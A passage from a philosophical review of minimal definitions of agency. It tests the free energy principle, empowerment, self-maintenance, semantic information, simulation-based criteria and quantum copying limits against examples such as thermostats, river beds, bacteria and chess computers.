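where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque. This is exactly the usual engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

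The description is therefore accurate, but the model it attributes to the governor is close to trivial. While the load on the engine is constant, we read the governor as expecting the angle ψ₀ whatever its arms are doing. The blog post *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* makes a similar complaint about thermostats. We can say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true, but it is easier to think of the thermostat as a feedback controller.

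Baltieri and colleagues add that we could just as well call the engine the agent and the governor its environment. They conclude that the model belongs to the scientist, and that looking for it inside the governor is a category mistake. The variances and the large α represent an observer's uncertainty and assumptions, not parts of the machine. They compare looking for the model in the governor to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron, computes the force and then applies it.

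### "As if" inference

Friston and colleagues can accept much of this, because they claim only that a system *looks as if* it infers external states. They argue that nobody can tell whether inference explains a system's internal dynamics or merely describes them, because the blanket hides the internal states from observers. This isn't convincing as a general claim, because anyone can open a thermostat, and Friston and colleagues themselves mention that neuroscientists breach the brain's blanket with invasive procedures.

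The "as if" reply answers the charge of mistaking a tool for a feature of the world, but an "as if" description is too easy to find. Friston and colleagues mention a theorem in statistics that, for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. As with the proof that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal, we can't use such a description to identify agents unless we add a reason to prefer it.

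### Strange particles

Friston and colleagues add further conditions. They call anything with a blanket, whatever its size, a "particle", and distinguish several kinds. An inert particle has no active states, so its internal states can't show in its behaviour. Their example is the interior of a black hole. An active particle has some active states, and is also conservative if random disturbances to it are negligible, as they arguably are for all large objects. A conservative particle is strange if its active states don't directly influence its internal states.

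A strange particle's actions affect its internal states only through its senses. We can therefore read those internal states as encoding beliefs about the particle's own actions as well as about the outside world. Friston and colleagues attribute the apparent agency of strange particles to these beliefs about their own actions. Friston's earlier *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) similarly separates beliefs about what to do from the active states that do it.

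Their example is a fish that, to an observer, seems to search for particles of food. On their reading, the fish believes that the world carries it through the water and brings food to its mouth. The fish's movements make this belief true, but it doesn't know that it is the one moving.

This class is narrower, and it probably excludes the doorstop. Neighbouring layers of a doorstop exchange heat in both directions, so the layer the core acts on also acts directly on the core. A bacterium plausibly qualifies, because its motors affect its internal signals mainly by moving it to places where its receptors detect something different. So does the Watt governor, if we ignore the force the valve exerts on the arms. The spindle moves the arms, the arms move the valve, and the valve affects the arms only through the engine. A thermostat also plausibly qualifies if it has a smoothly moving dial instead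 of a switch. Friston and colleagues accept that the behaviour of such simple things can be "so elemental as to be trivial".

But the class also seems to include things that control nothing. Suppose water flows down through the four basins of a garden fountain, leaving each basin at a rate proportional to its depth, and a pump returns it from the fourth basin to the first. Rain falls only into the first basin. Let the first basin be external, the second sensory, the third internal and the fourth active. If the basins have the same area, the depth of the third, h₃, changes at the rate

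h₃′ = k(h₂ − h₃),

so h₂ = h₃ + h₃′/k. If k is 0.1 per minute and the third basin is 20 cm deep and rising by 1 cm a minute, the second must be 30 cm deep. Different histories of the second basin therefore lead to different histories of the third, and the fourth basin never affects the third directly. The last three basins form a strange particle, and we can read the depth of the third as a belief about the rain-fed basin above and the basin it fills below.

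This model isn't trivial in the simplest sense, because the belief attributed to the fountain changes with the depth of the water. A stricter test is whether success requires these changes. But the free energy principle defines a system's preferences as its most probable sensory histories, so the fountain prefers whatever water levels it usually has. This is like observing what the river bed does and then counting that as good. Taken literally, the definition also has the odd implication that a chronically ill dog prefers its symptoms.

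According to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), a strange particle can't infer that it causes its own actions, because it has no beliefs about its internal states. The paper therefore describes a metacognitive particle, which has higher internal states that encode beliefs about lower ones. *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (2024) notes that we can repeat this step to get beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Having beliefs about its own beliefs brings a particle closer to a person's sense of being the author of an action. But if conditional independence is again what makes the higher states count as beliefs, a fountain with more basins may qualify too. If conditional independence isn't enough, the definition needs something else even at the lower level.

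### Adding criteria for agency

Some recent work treats active inference as one part of agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a way to measure the agency of AI systems. They use three criteria from Davidson, which are intentionality (acting on beliefs and desires), rationality (choosing actions that follow from a world-model) and explainability (having actions that an observer can trace to internal states). In their models, probabilities over hidden states serve as beliefs, and preferences over observations serve as desires.

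As a measure of agency they use empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that a choice of action could carry about the next observation. Their simulated agent is in a small maze with two arms. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and a cue shows which is which. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue, but it can't leave an arm once it has entered. They calculate its empowerment in three situations:

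- At the start, it has 1 bit. Left and right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so it has only two distinguishable actions.
- In either arm, it has 0 bits, because every action leads to the same observation.
- After it has seen the cue, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, because all three actions now lead to different observations.

Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency. Yet the same agent can reach any of the three within one move, so empowerment seems to measure an agent's situation more than what kind of thing it is. The result also depends on what we count as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent's observations include its position, and its empowerment is at the maximum from the start. Empowerment also doesn't require a real choice. A thermostat has 1 bit of empowerment if heating and not heating lead to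 different readings, even though its rule always determines which it does.

This definition also fails the independence test, since it starts from beliefs and desires. That needn't matter for grading AI systems, but it means the definition is no longer a weaker alternative to the standard account.

Horibe and Suzuki try to find agency in the system's own dynamics instead. They object that the free energy principle blurs the difference between those dynamics and an observer's description. On their view, an agent compresses its microscopic details into a few large-scale variables, which constrain those details. The agent also uses these variables to anticipate a future state, and corrects itself when what happens differs from what it anticipated. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before oxygen runs out. If a loss of oxygen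 no longer follows the rise in temperature, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response.

The river bed arguably meets the first part of this definition, because the threshold at which its gravel moves summarises the arrangement of many grains and affects which of them move next. It lacks anticipation. However, Horibe and Suzuki also characterise agency partly by how far a system's dynamics escape the observer's model, so agency again depends on the observer, as it does for Rovelli's independent agents. Their bacterial example suggests survival as a better standard. Turning down respiration at the wrong time is a mistake because it makes the bacterium less likely to survive, whatever an observer can predict.

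## Self-maintenance and the information a system needs to survive

A mistimed response can kill a bacterium, but packing gravel too loosely does no comparable harm to a river bed. Some theorists conclude that modelling isn't enough for agency and that something must also be at stake for the system. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned this view into a definition in *Defining Agency*, and Barzegar and colleagues later considered using that definition to avoid counting the electron as an agent.

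Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to some goal or norm. They expect nobody to dispute this description. Many definitions in robotics and artificial intelligence stop at about this point and leave words such as "goal", "sensing" and "action" unexplained. Barandiaran and colleagues split the description into three conditions and ask what kind of organisation could meet them.

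### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

The individuality condition requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because someone uses them together. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, we would face the same regress as with attributed beliefs. A living cell avoids the regress by making and repairing its own membrane.

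Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the active source of what it does. This is hard to define by whether the agent powers its own actions, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment may not identify the source either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start.

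Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Each affects how the other changes:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E).

So far the two are on equal terms. But F and G also depend on background conditions, and at certain times the agent changes some of these conditions, p, itself:

Δp = H(S).

The diver uses their muscles to leave the support of the ground, and gravity then pulls them down. Someone who slips also loses that support, but not through their own muscular action.

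The third condition, normativity, requires that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet doesn't meet this condition because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in a person's body but don't serve any of that person's own norms. A kitten lying against its mother gets warmth that serves its own norm of staying alive, but the mother regulates the interaction.

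The full definition replaces these conditions with a description of a mechanism. It has two parts:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down if we isolated it from the rest. The network also needs certain conditions in its environment.
2. The system modulates its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of these processes.

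The first part of the definition determines what belongs to the system and what the system needs. The second requires the system itself to supply some of what it needs. Neither part mentions beliefs or desires, so the definition passes the independence test, as long as we can explain "needs" without them.

### The bacterium, the river bed and the virus

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane and enzymes that the metabolism depends on. The bacterium moves towards more sugar by changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation, and the sugar keeps the metabolism going. However, the bacterium isn't an agent in everything that happens to it. When water passes through a cell's membrane by osmosis, the cell may benefit, but its organisation doesn't drive the flow. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define a system as an agent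 *for a particular interaction*.

They don't discuss river beds or thermostats, but the definition gives fairly clear results for both. A river bed has no network of processes to maintain, although a bed that hardens resists erosion, which looks like self-maintenance. Its grains don't sustain one another, and if the river dried up, the bed would stay as it was, probably for longer. The flowing water doesn't depend on the bed in the required way either, because it would run downhill without a channel.

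A thermostat fails for a different reason. It arguably modulates its interaction with the room by switching the heater on and off. But people made its parts and chose 20 degrees as the right temperature. If the room drops to 10 degrees, the people get cold, but the thermostat isn't harmed.

A candle flame is harder to classify. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning wax produces more heat. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame meets the first part of the definition. The hot gas also rises and pulls in fresh air, which keeps the flame alight. This meets the second part if we describe the air flow as a condition that the flame modulates, but not if we describe it as an ordinary part of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeller's choice, and would like a more principled way to decide. Until there is one, the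 definition doesn't fully pass the redescription test.

Viruses are a test case for the condition of individuality. Moreno and Mossio (2015), whose account of biological autonomy belongs to the same tradition, count bacteria as agents but not viruses. According to Barzegar and colleagues, this is because a virus has the capacities of an agent only when it is part of something much more complex, usually a cell. The cell has what Moreno and Mossio call a closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme channels a reaction. In a closed set, each constraint depends on others in the set for its production or repair. A virus can't make its own protein coat, so it relies on the cell's constraints.

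Selection history gives a different result. The proteins on a virus's surface evolved to fit the receptors of its host, so they have a function and can fail to perform it. If having states with evolved functions and responding to them were enough for agency, a virus could reasonably count as an agent.

### Which correlations does a system need?

Barandiaran and colleagues explain what kind of system has something at stake, but not how much of its information about the environment is relevant to that stake. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure this in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They call all correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information, and the part that the system needs to keep existing semantic information. Their definition refers only to how a system behaves in its environment, so unlike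 theories based on selection, it applies to systems that never evolved.

The measure requires a viability function, V, which measures how well the system exists at some later time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, so viability is high when the system is likely to be in one of only a few states. They chose it because living things occupy a tiny proportion of the arrangements their atoms could have. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate is that there are about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every living one. A system whose state is spread widely over the possibilities is therefore almost certainly dead. But a system can have low entropy without being alive, and a human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros would also keep a low entropy. The next example uses a more intuitive alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention, which is the probability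 that the system can still maintain itself.

To find out whether a correlation matters, we scramble it. Imagine a large collection of systems, each in its own environment. We keep all the systems and all the environments but pair them up again at random. In symbols, we replace the joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). We then let everything run until τ and compare the results. The value of the information is

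ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

When viability is the probability of survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure is the same as Rovelli's, which is the rise in the risk of death when we erase a correlation. Their main addition is partial scrambling, which preserves some distinctions in the environment and erases others. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation we can keep without changing the system's viability.

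Suppose food is equally likely to be on a forager's left or right, and the forager survives only if it goes the right way. One bit of its internal state always matches the food's side. A second bit always matches some irrelevant fact, such as whether a distant pond contains an odd or even number of fish. The forager and its environment share 2 bits. We can scramble them in three ways:

| What we scramble | Bits kept | Probability of survival |
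|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| The bit about the fish | 1 | 1 |
| The bit about the food | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both bits | 0 | 0.5 |

The value of the information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Only the bit about the food is needed to keep survival at the same level, so 1 of the 2 bits is semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a forager that shares 1,001 bits with its environment, only one of which is semantic because the other 1,000 are irrelevant.

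In their own simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent that starts in the middle knows which one. This gives it log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in one of the three middle places or at the right end. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so it needs only about 1.37 bits.

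Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that uses the same knowledge to move away from the food. It too has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because the amount includes every correlation that affects survival, whether it helps or harms the agent. Only the value of the information differs between the two agents. It is 22.1 bits of entropy for the agent that seeks food and −13.7 bits for the one that avoids it. They treat a negative value as a way for information to misrepresent the world.

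The measure is almost zero for a rock. If we swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble to dust within a year as before. The measure is no higher for hurricanes over an hour, as long as we move them to places with equally warm water and cool air. It is much higher for birds that have hidden food for the winter. If we moved them to other forests, they wouldn't find their stores, and more of them would die.

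Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more of an autonomous agent it is. They leave open whether to measure this by the amount of information, its value or something else. They also set aside the question of internal models, so agency under this definition depends on whether a system's correlations with its environment matter to its survival, not on whether it models that environment. Unlike covariation, this relation has a direction, because it is defined by what the bacterium needs and not by what its surroundings need.

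### Foragers, planets and controllers

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the measure on a more realistic forager. It moves across a plane at a constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. It can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a smaller distance r. When it detects food, it turns towards it and keeps going until it collects some. The researchers gradually made the sensor less accurate, simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels, and measured viability by average lifetime.

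Small errors made almost no difference. Once the noise passed a threshold, lifetimes fell steeply, because the forager began to miss its targets. The threshold depends only on the two distances. In bits per detection, it is

log₂ (π / arcsin(r/R)).

If r is half of R, the sensor can be wrong by up to 30 degrees and the forager will still pass close enough to the food, so the forager needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If r is a tenth of R, the sensor can be wrong by only about 6 degrees, and the forager needs about 5 bits. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same for the three other styles of movement that Sowinski and colleagues tried, including a random walk.

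This threshold only approximates the 2018 definition, which requires viability to stay exactly the same. Even a small error makes the forager's path slightly longer, which slightly shortens its life. Under the exact definition, every bit of precision is therefore semantic, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits. To get a sensible answer, we have to allow a small loss of viability and choose how large it can be.

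Other work applies the measure to very different systems. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) uses it to study life on a planetary scale, and notes that practical use requires simpler definitions of viability and simpler ways to scramble information. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reviews applications to synthetic cells and to networks, where the threshold depends on how the parts are connected. It also describes a possible flow reactor experiment in which memory of earlier conditions could make a chemical system more productive. The gain would be proportional to the information that successive environments share.

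An agent needs to use information correctly as well as have the right amount of it. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) compares two controllers that face one of two equally likely challenges and must give the matching response. Their sensors are wrong 10% of the time, their memories 5% and their actuators 10%. One controller acts on what it remembers, and the other does the opposite. At every stage, the two controllers transmit the same amount of information, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%.

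Information is still necessary. LuValle and colleagues prove that a controller needs at least about 0.25 bits at every stage to match the first controller's success rate, if there is no other route from the challenge to the response. But the two controllers differ only in how their responses relate to the task. So if we define agency by semantic information, its value is a better choice than its amount.

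### Is persistence a norm?

Value must be measured by some standard, and both proposals use the system's own continued existence. Barandiaran and colleagues think this gives the system a norm. A living thing is precarious: it would fall apart if it stopped working. They infer that there is something it *ought* to do, from its own standpoint and not just an observer's.

A bacterium will fall apart unless it feeds, but it is less clear that it ought to feed. A candle flame also goes out without oxygen, and few people would say that going out is bad for the flame. The bacterium can do much more to avoid its end, but that doesn't seem to make its end matter any more than the flame's.

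Survival also seems to be the wrong norm for some organisms. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. If survival is the norm, a salmon that spawns has failed, whereas an account based on evolved function easily explains why it has succeeded. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they allow that a habit or a pattern of brain activity may also maintain itself and so have its own norms. But a smoking habit maintains itself while damaging the smoker's lungs, and we then need to know whether the smoker's norm is the habit's or the body's.

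Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, which brings back some of the problems of a goal assigned from outside. They reply that viability is at least defined for every physical system, that almost any other goal requires an agent to keep existing, and that it may be possible to derive the function from the system's dynamics. In practice, scientists have a wide choice of functions. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), for example, uses the capacity of a molecular communication channel, which has little to do with whether anything survives.

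I think a minimal definition can manage without the "ought". Whether a system's responses help to keep it going is a factual question, which a biologist can answer without deciding whether survival is good for bacteria. The answer is enough to separate the bacterium from the thermostat. But we lose the claim that something is at stake *for the system*, which was the original reason for adding self-maintenance. Barandiaran (2025) keeps that claim in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, arguing that we need concepts such as norms, intentions and reasons to understand purposeful systems, from protocells (simple precursors of living cells) to humans.

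### How the result depends on time, place and boundary

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their measure depends on the timescale, on where we divide the system from its environment, and on the starting distribution. For humans, they suggest a timescale between a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, and about a hundred years.

The timescale matters even for rocks. Suppose half of a group of boulders are limestone in a desert and the other half are granite in a rainy valley. If we shuffle them, they will all still be there in a year. But over 100,000 years, the rain may dissolve any limestone in the valley. Shuffling puts half of the limestone there, which is a quarter of all the boulders, so the survival rate falls from 1 to 0.75. The value of the information is then 0.25, and the single bit that connects rock type with location is semantic.

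The choice of viability function also matters for the river bed. According to the gravel formula, the bed that is loose in the gentle season and tight in the flood season moves about 0.045 units of gravel in either season. If we pair packing and season at random, the bed is sometimes loose in the flood season and moves 0.126 units, and sometimes tight in the gentle season and moves none. The average rises by about a fifth, to 0.054. The bed's one bit of information about the season is therefore semantic if viability means keeping gravel in place, but its value is zero if viability means that there is still a river bed next year.

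Redrawing the boundary can also remove semantic information. A bird's memory of where it hid its food is information about the environment if the system is the bird alone, but it is information about another part of the system if the system includes the hidden food. LuValle and colleagues found a related effect using a different measure, which shows which of two neighbouring regions in a simple computer simulation influences the other more. When they widened one region from 6 cells to 20, the direction of greater influence reversed, although the widening also changed the rules that some of the cells followed.

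The richness of the environment matters too. Sowinski and colleagues calculate how long a forager with a useless sensor lives on average:

(s₀/μ) / (1 − v/v*).

Here s₀ is the forager's initial fuel, μ is the rate at which it burns fuel, and v is its speed. At the speed v*, it would collect as much energy as it burns just by running into food. At half that speed, its expected lifetime is twice as long as its initial fuel alone would last, and this lifetime grows without limit as its speed approaches v*. Denser food lowers v*, so in a rich enough environment the forager needs no information. By this measure, a bacterium may stop being an agent if we move it from poor water to a rich broth, although nothing inside it has changed.

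Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the timescale, boundary and starting distribution that maximise semantic information. The bacterium would then count as an agent again, since in some environments it needs information about where the food is. But the same rule would also select the 100,000 years in which the boulders have the most semantic information.

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition can help here. If we first require a network of processes that would run down without one another, and only then ask which correlations help to maintain it, we exclude the boulders and the river bed, which have no such network. The network also gives us a reason to draw the boundary around the bird alone rather than around the bird and its stores. The flame remains a borderline case, but it probably has little semantic information, since most flames would burn just as long if we swapped them between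 similar candles in similar rooms.

### Artefacts that don't maintain themselves

A chess computer may represent the board accurately and choose excellent moves, but it will last just as long if it loses every game. The correlation between its memory and the board therefore does not help it survive. An ordinary thermostat's information about temperature does not help it survive either. If self-maintenance is necessary for agency, neither device is an agent. The goal-achieving systems described by Richens and colleagues would not be agents either, however accurate their world-models, unless they also maintain themselves.

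The two accounts of self-maintenance exclude slightly different artefacts. Suppose a thermostat hangs in a mountain hut, where frost would crack its circuits. If we scramble the match between its state and the temperature, the hut may freeze and the thermostat may break, so the thermostat has semantic information. Even a thermostat in a city flat has some when measured over ten years, because its owner will throw it away if it stops working properly. Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude both thermostats, since neither produces or repairs its own parts.

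They think life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions, but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live* relies on life not being necessary to argue that groups of people, and people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Tomczyk holds that the standard account of agency, which is based on intention, can't establish this.

We could also drop survival from the measure. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, counts information as semantic if erasing it changes the future course of the system, whether or not it changes how long the system lasts. Bartlett intends this to cover living, non-living and technological systems. The thermostat and the chess computer then have plenty of semantic information, but so does the river bed, because it would respond differently to the next flood if we erased the effect of past floods on its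 packing. If we defined agency this way, we would again be counting any system whose past affects its future as an agent.

Whether it is wrong to exclude the chess computer depends on what we want the word "agent" for. If we want to predict what a system will do or hold it to a task, its ability to choose moves matters and its upkeep doesn't. If we want to know whether it acts on its own behalf, its lack of any interests seems a decisive reason to exclude it. Barandiaran and colleagues have the second question in mind when they say we shouldn't treat a system that only meets norms imposed from outside as a model of agency.

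Barzegar and colleagues reply that accounts based on self-maintenance describe a stronger kind of agency than the minimum. Their own norm, that a system uses its model in later interactions, is much easier to meet than a norm of survival. They also object to Moreno and Mossio's requirement of a clear boundary between agent and environment, because they think this boundary can change with the context.

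They are right that self-maintenance is a stronger requirement, since the thermostat meets their definition but doesn't maintain itself. But the river bed also meets their definition, which may therefore be too weak to define any kind of agency. Their reply would succeed if some condition weaker than self-maintenance excluded the river bed but still included the chess computer.

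## Stricter thresholds: memory, simulation, copying and integration

A condition that excludes the river bed but includes the chess computer would probably concern what a system does between receiving information and acting on it. The packing of a river bed affects the next flood directly, whereas a chess computer works out what several moves would lead to before it makes one. There are several ways to define this difference precisely, most of them without reference to beliefs or desires.

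### A record and a model

In *The Physics of 'Now'*, Hartle describes a robot that keeps its records of the environment separate from its model of the environment. The robot is an example of an "information gathering and utilizing system", a class that also includes people and human societies. Hartle is explaining why we divide time into past, present and future, not defining agency.

The robot has a row of registers, P₀ to Pₙ. At regular intervals it erases the image in the last register, moves every other image along by one, and puts a new image in P₀. Two processes use these images:

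- Process U uses all of them to update a schema, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters to the robot. The schema might contain the positions of food and predators, and rough rules such as that objects usually fall.
- Process C combines the schema with the newest image to predict what will happen and decide what to do. The older images affect C only through the schema.

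Suppose a robot frog's four registers show a fly at 1, 3, 5 and 7 cm. U can reduce these images to "moving right at 2 cm per interval". C adds 2 cm to the newest position and aims at 9 cm. Once the schema contains the fly's speed, the frog no longer needs the older images.

Hartle calls C "conscious" and U "unconscious", but only as shorthand for the mechanical description, so the design passes the independence test.

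Hartle also imagines a robot with no schema, which feeds every register straight into C. It would recalculate the fly's speed each time and also aim at 9 cm, so we can't always tell from a system's behaviour whether it has a schema. This robot remembers and predicts, but it doesn't store a model. Hartle doubts that evolution would favour it, because it uses too much computation on old details. *What are the Realities* (2021) adds that many real computers gather data without constructing a schema.

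The packing of a river bed is more like a schema than a row of registers, because it summarises past flows without recording each one. But the bed has nothing like C, since no part of it combines the packing with the present flow to produce a prediction before the gravel moves. The thermostat has no such part either. A bacterium compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago. We could describe this as predicting whether there is more sugar ahead, but the comparison controls the flagella without a separate prediction step. Requiring a separate process like C would therefore exclude the bacterium as well as the river bed.

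### Simulation before action

Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, argues that the key ability is using memory without acting on it. The roundworm *C. elegans* and the sea slug *Aplysia* can learn, but learning only reshapes the circuits that connect a stimulus to a response. A person, however, can remember something without doing anything about it. Briegel infers that more complex animals have a platform on which they can replay memories without moving.

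Projective simulation is a design for an artificial agent with a platform of this kind. Its memory is a network of clips, which are very short episodes of perceiving and acting. It works like this:

1. A perception activates one clip.
2. This clip activates a neighbouring one, which activates another, and so on. Each step is random, but some connections are more likely than others.
3. When the walk reaches a clip with a certain feature, the agent acts.
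4. If the action earns a reward, every connection along the path becomes stronger.

The agent can also combine or alter clips at random, so the walk may pass through episodes that never happened. These fictitious clips can trigger real actions, just as memories can.

*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) explains the design with a simple game. An attacker shows a left or right arrow and then moves in that direction. The defender has to move the same way but doesn't know at first what the arrows mean. Suppose that for a right arrow, moving left and moving right each start with a weight of 1, and every successful block adds 1 to the weight of the move used. After eight successes, moving right has a weight of 9 and moving left still has 1, so the defender responds to a right arrow by moving right 90% of the time.

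Briegel distinguishes three levels of agent. A reflex agent responds only to the present stimulus. An agent that replays its memories before acting can respond to its whole past but tends to repeat old patterns. An agent that also recombines its memories can do something new. Barzegar and colleagues based their scale on Briegel's paper, but their middle level involves feedback between data models instead of replay.

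If we require replay, the river bed, the thermostat, the bacterium, the worm and the slug are not agents. A chess computer qualifies if we also count working through moves that nobody has played. Requiring simulation therefore includes the chess computer and excludes the river bed, as Barzegar and colleagues need. But simulation isn't a weaker requirement than self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains itself without simulating anything. Barzegar and colleagues therefore can't use simulation to show that self-maintaining agents are a special case of a more basic kind.

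Simulation doesn't seem to presuppose a mind. Briegel says that the agent needn't be conscious, and Räz points out that nothing in the model represents reasons or intentions. The model's rewards are more of a problem, because the designers of the arrow game decide what counts as success, as a thermostat's designers do.

It is also hard to detect simulation from outside. Suppose a perception leads to clip 2 with a probability of 60% and to clip 3 with a probability of 40%. Clip 2 leads to action A 90% of the time and clip 3 does so 50% of the time. The probability of A is then

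0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

A device that rolled a weighted die would behave the same way. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, accept that a table of such probabilities can summarise the simplest agents, but reply that the table leaves out how the action came about, through many small steps in a memory shaped by the agent's own history.

This reply is more convincing when the agent is still learning. If action A earns a reward after the walk passes through clip 2, the connection between clip 2 and A becomes stronger. Any other perception that leads to clip 2 is then more likely to lead to A. A table with a separate entry for each perception wouldn't generalise like this. Someone could still program the table to change all the right entries together, so we would have to look inside the agent to tell which mechanism it uses.

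Briegel and Müller require genuine randomness because they are defending free will, but they accept that an agent with a good pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic, would behave similarly in most situations. A minimal definition of agency can omit this requirement.

### Learning and changing rules

Räz proposes that learning is necessary for agency because an agent must control its actions, control requires the mechanism behind those actions to be the agent's own, and an agent makes a mechanism its own by acquiring it through learning.

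Räz distinguishes learning from merely depending on the past, because learning normally makes behaviour more successful. This excludes the river bed, unless an observer invents a goal for it. But requiring learning also excludes newborn babies, as Räz accepts, and any animal whose behaviour is entirely innate. Copies are another difficulty. Suppose we train a defender until it blocks 90% of attacks and then copy its weights into a new machine. The new machine works and behaves the same way, but it has never learned anything. If only the first machine is an agent, that is entirely because of their different histories.

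The Class III condition proposed by Kagan and colleagues is weaker, because the change a system makes to its own rule needn't be an improvement. Their adaptive memristor meets it without learning anything or having a goal. They treat the condition only as necessary, but they write that adaptivity can be regarded as "a minimal expression of agency", which comes close to making it sufficient.

Kagan and colleagues give two main reasons for looking at how a system processes information. First, behaviour can be misleading. A better poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems with very different mechanisms may behave alike. Second, systems with fixed rules seem only to react. For instance, people with a form of blindsight can respond to objects they don't consciously see. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this involves fixed processing, and note that the patients report no sense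 of agency over these responses. However, these reports are evidence about what it takes to *feel* like an agent, and a bacterium may be an agent without feeling like one.

Their tests for a changing rule also need careful interpretation. In one, they fed each component a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured how strongly the output followed the input over successive four-second windows. This "gain" settled to a constant for the ordinary memristor and rose for the adaptive one. But the gain can change even if the rule doesn't. For example, the gain of a simple electrical filter that blocks high frequencies, which they put in Class II, could fall from almost 1 to about 0.02 over the same range. A test with a repeating square wave is better evidence. In that test, the delay between input and output stayed the same for the ordinary memristor but kept growing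 for the adaptive one.

Class III doesn't help Barzegar and colleagues answer the defenders of self-maintenance. A chess computer with a fixed program is in Class II, so it can't be an agent, however many moves ahead it searches. But the river bed is in Class III under one description.

### Why comparing actions requires copies

Adlam and colleagues require an agent to compare actions. On their account, it must be able to

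1. build a world-model, including its own place in the world,
2. use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and
3. reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

For example, suppose you are deciding whether to walk to work. The exercise is worth 5 to you, getting wet costs 10, and there is an 80% chance of rain. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is

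0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.

If taking the bus is worth more than −3, you should take the bus.

The first two conditions require copying. To build a model, you have to take in information about the weather without changing it. To compare actions, you have to start from the same model twice, once to imagine walking and once to imagine taking the bus. We rarely notice the copying because reading an ordinary record doesn't use it up.

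Quantum states are different. A qubit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 correctly. Quantum operations are linear, which means that the result for a combination is the same combination of the separate results. The machine therefore turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

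But two independent copies would be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. For instance, if 0 and 1 are equally likely, the machine's two qubits always give matching results, whereas two real copies would disagree half the time. So no machine can copy every unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

An agent could move an unknown state into its memory instead of copying it. But the state would then no longer be in the environment, so modelling it wouldn't help the agent decide what to do there.

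Imperfect copies are possible. The best machine that makes M equally good copies of any qubit gives each one a fidelity (the probability of passing a test for being the original state) of

(2M + 1)/(3M).

The fidelity is about 0.83 for two copies and 0.7 for ten, and it approaches 0.67 as the number of copies, M, grows. A random guess has an average fidelity of 0.5. An agent that wants to compare more actions therefore gets worse copies.

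### Choosing the best action

Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment supplies as many identical qubits as the agent needs. This removes the copying problem, but they argue that linearity still prevents the agent from choosing the best action.

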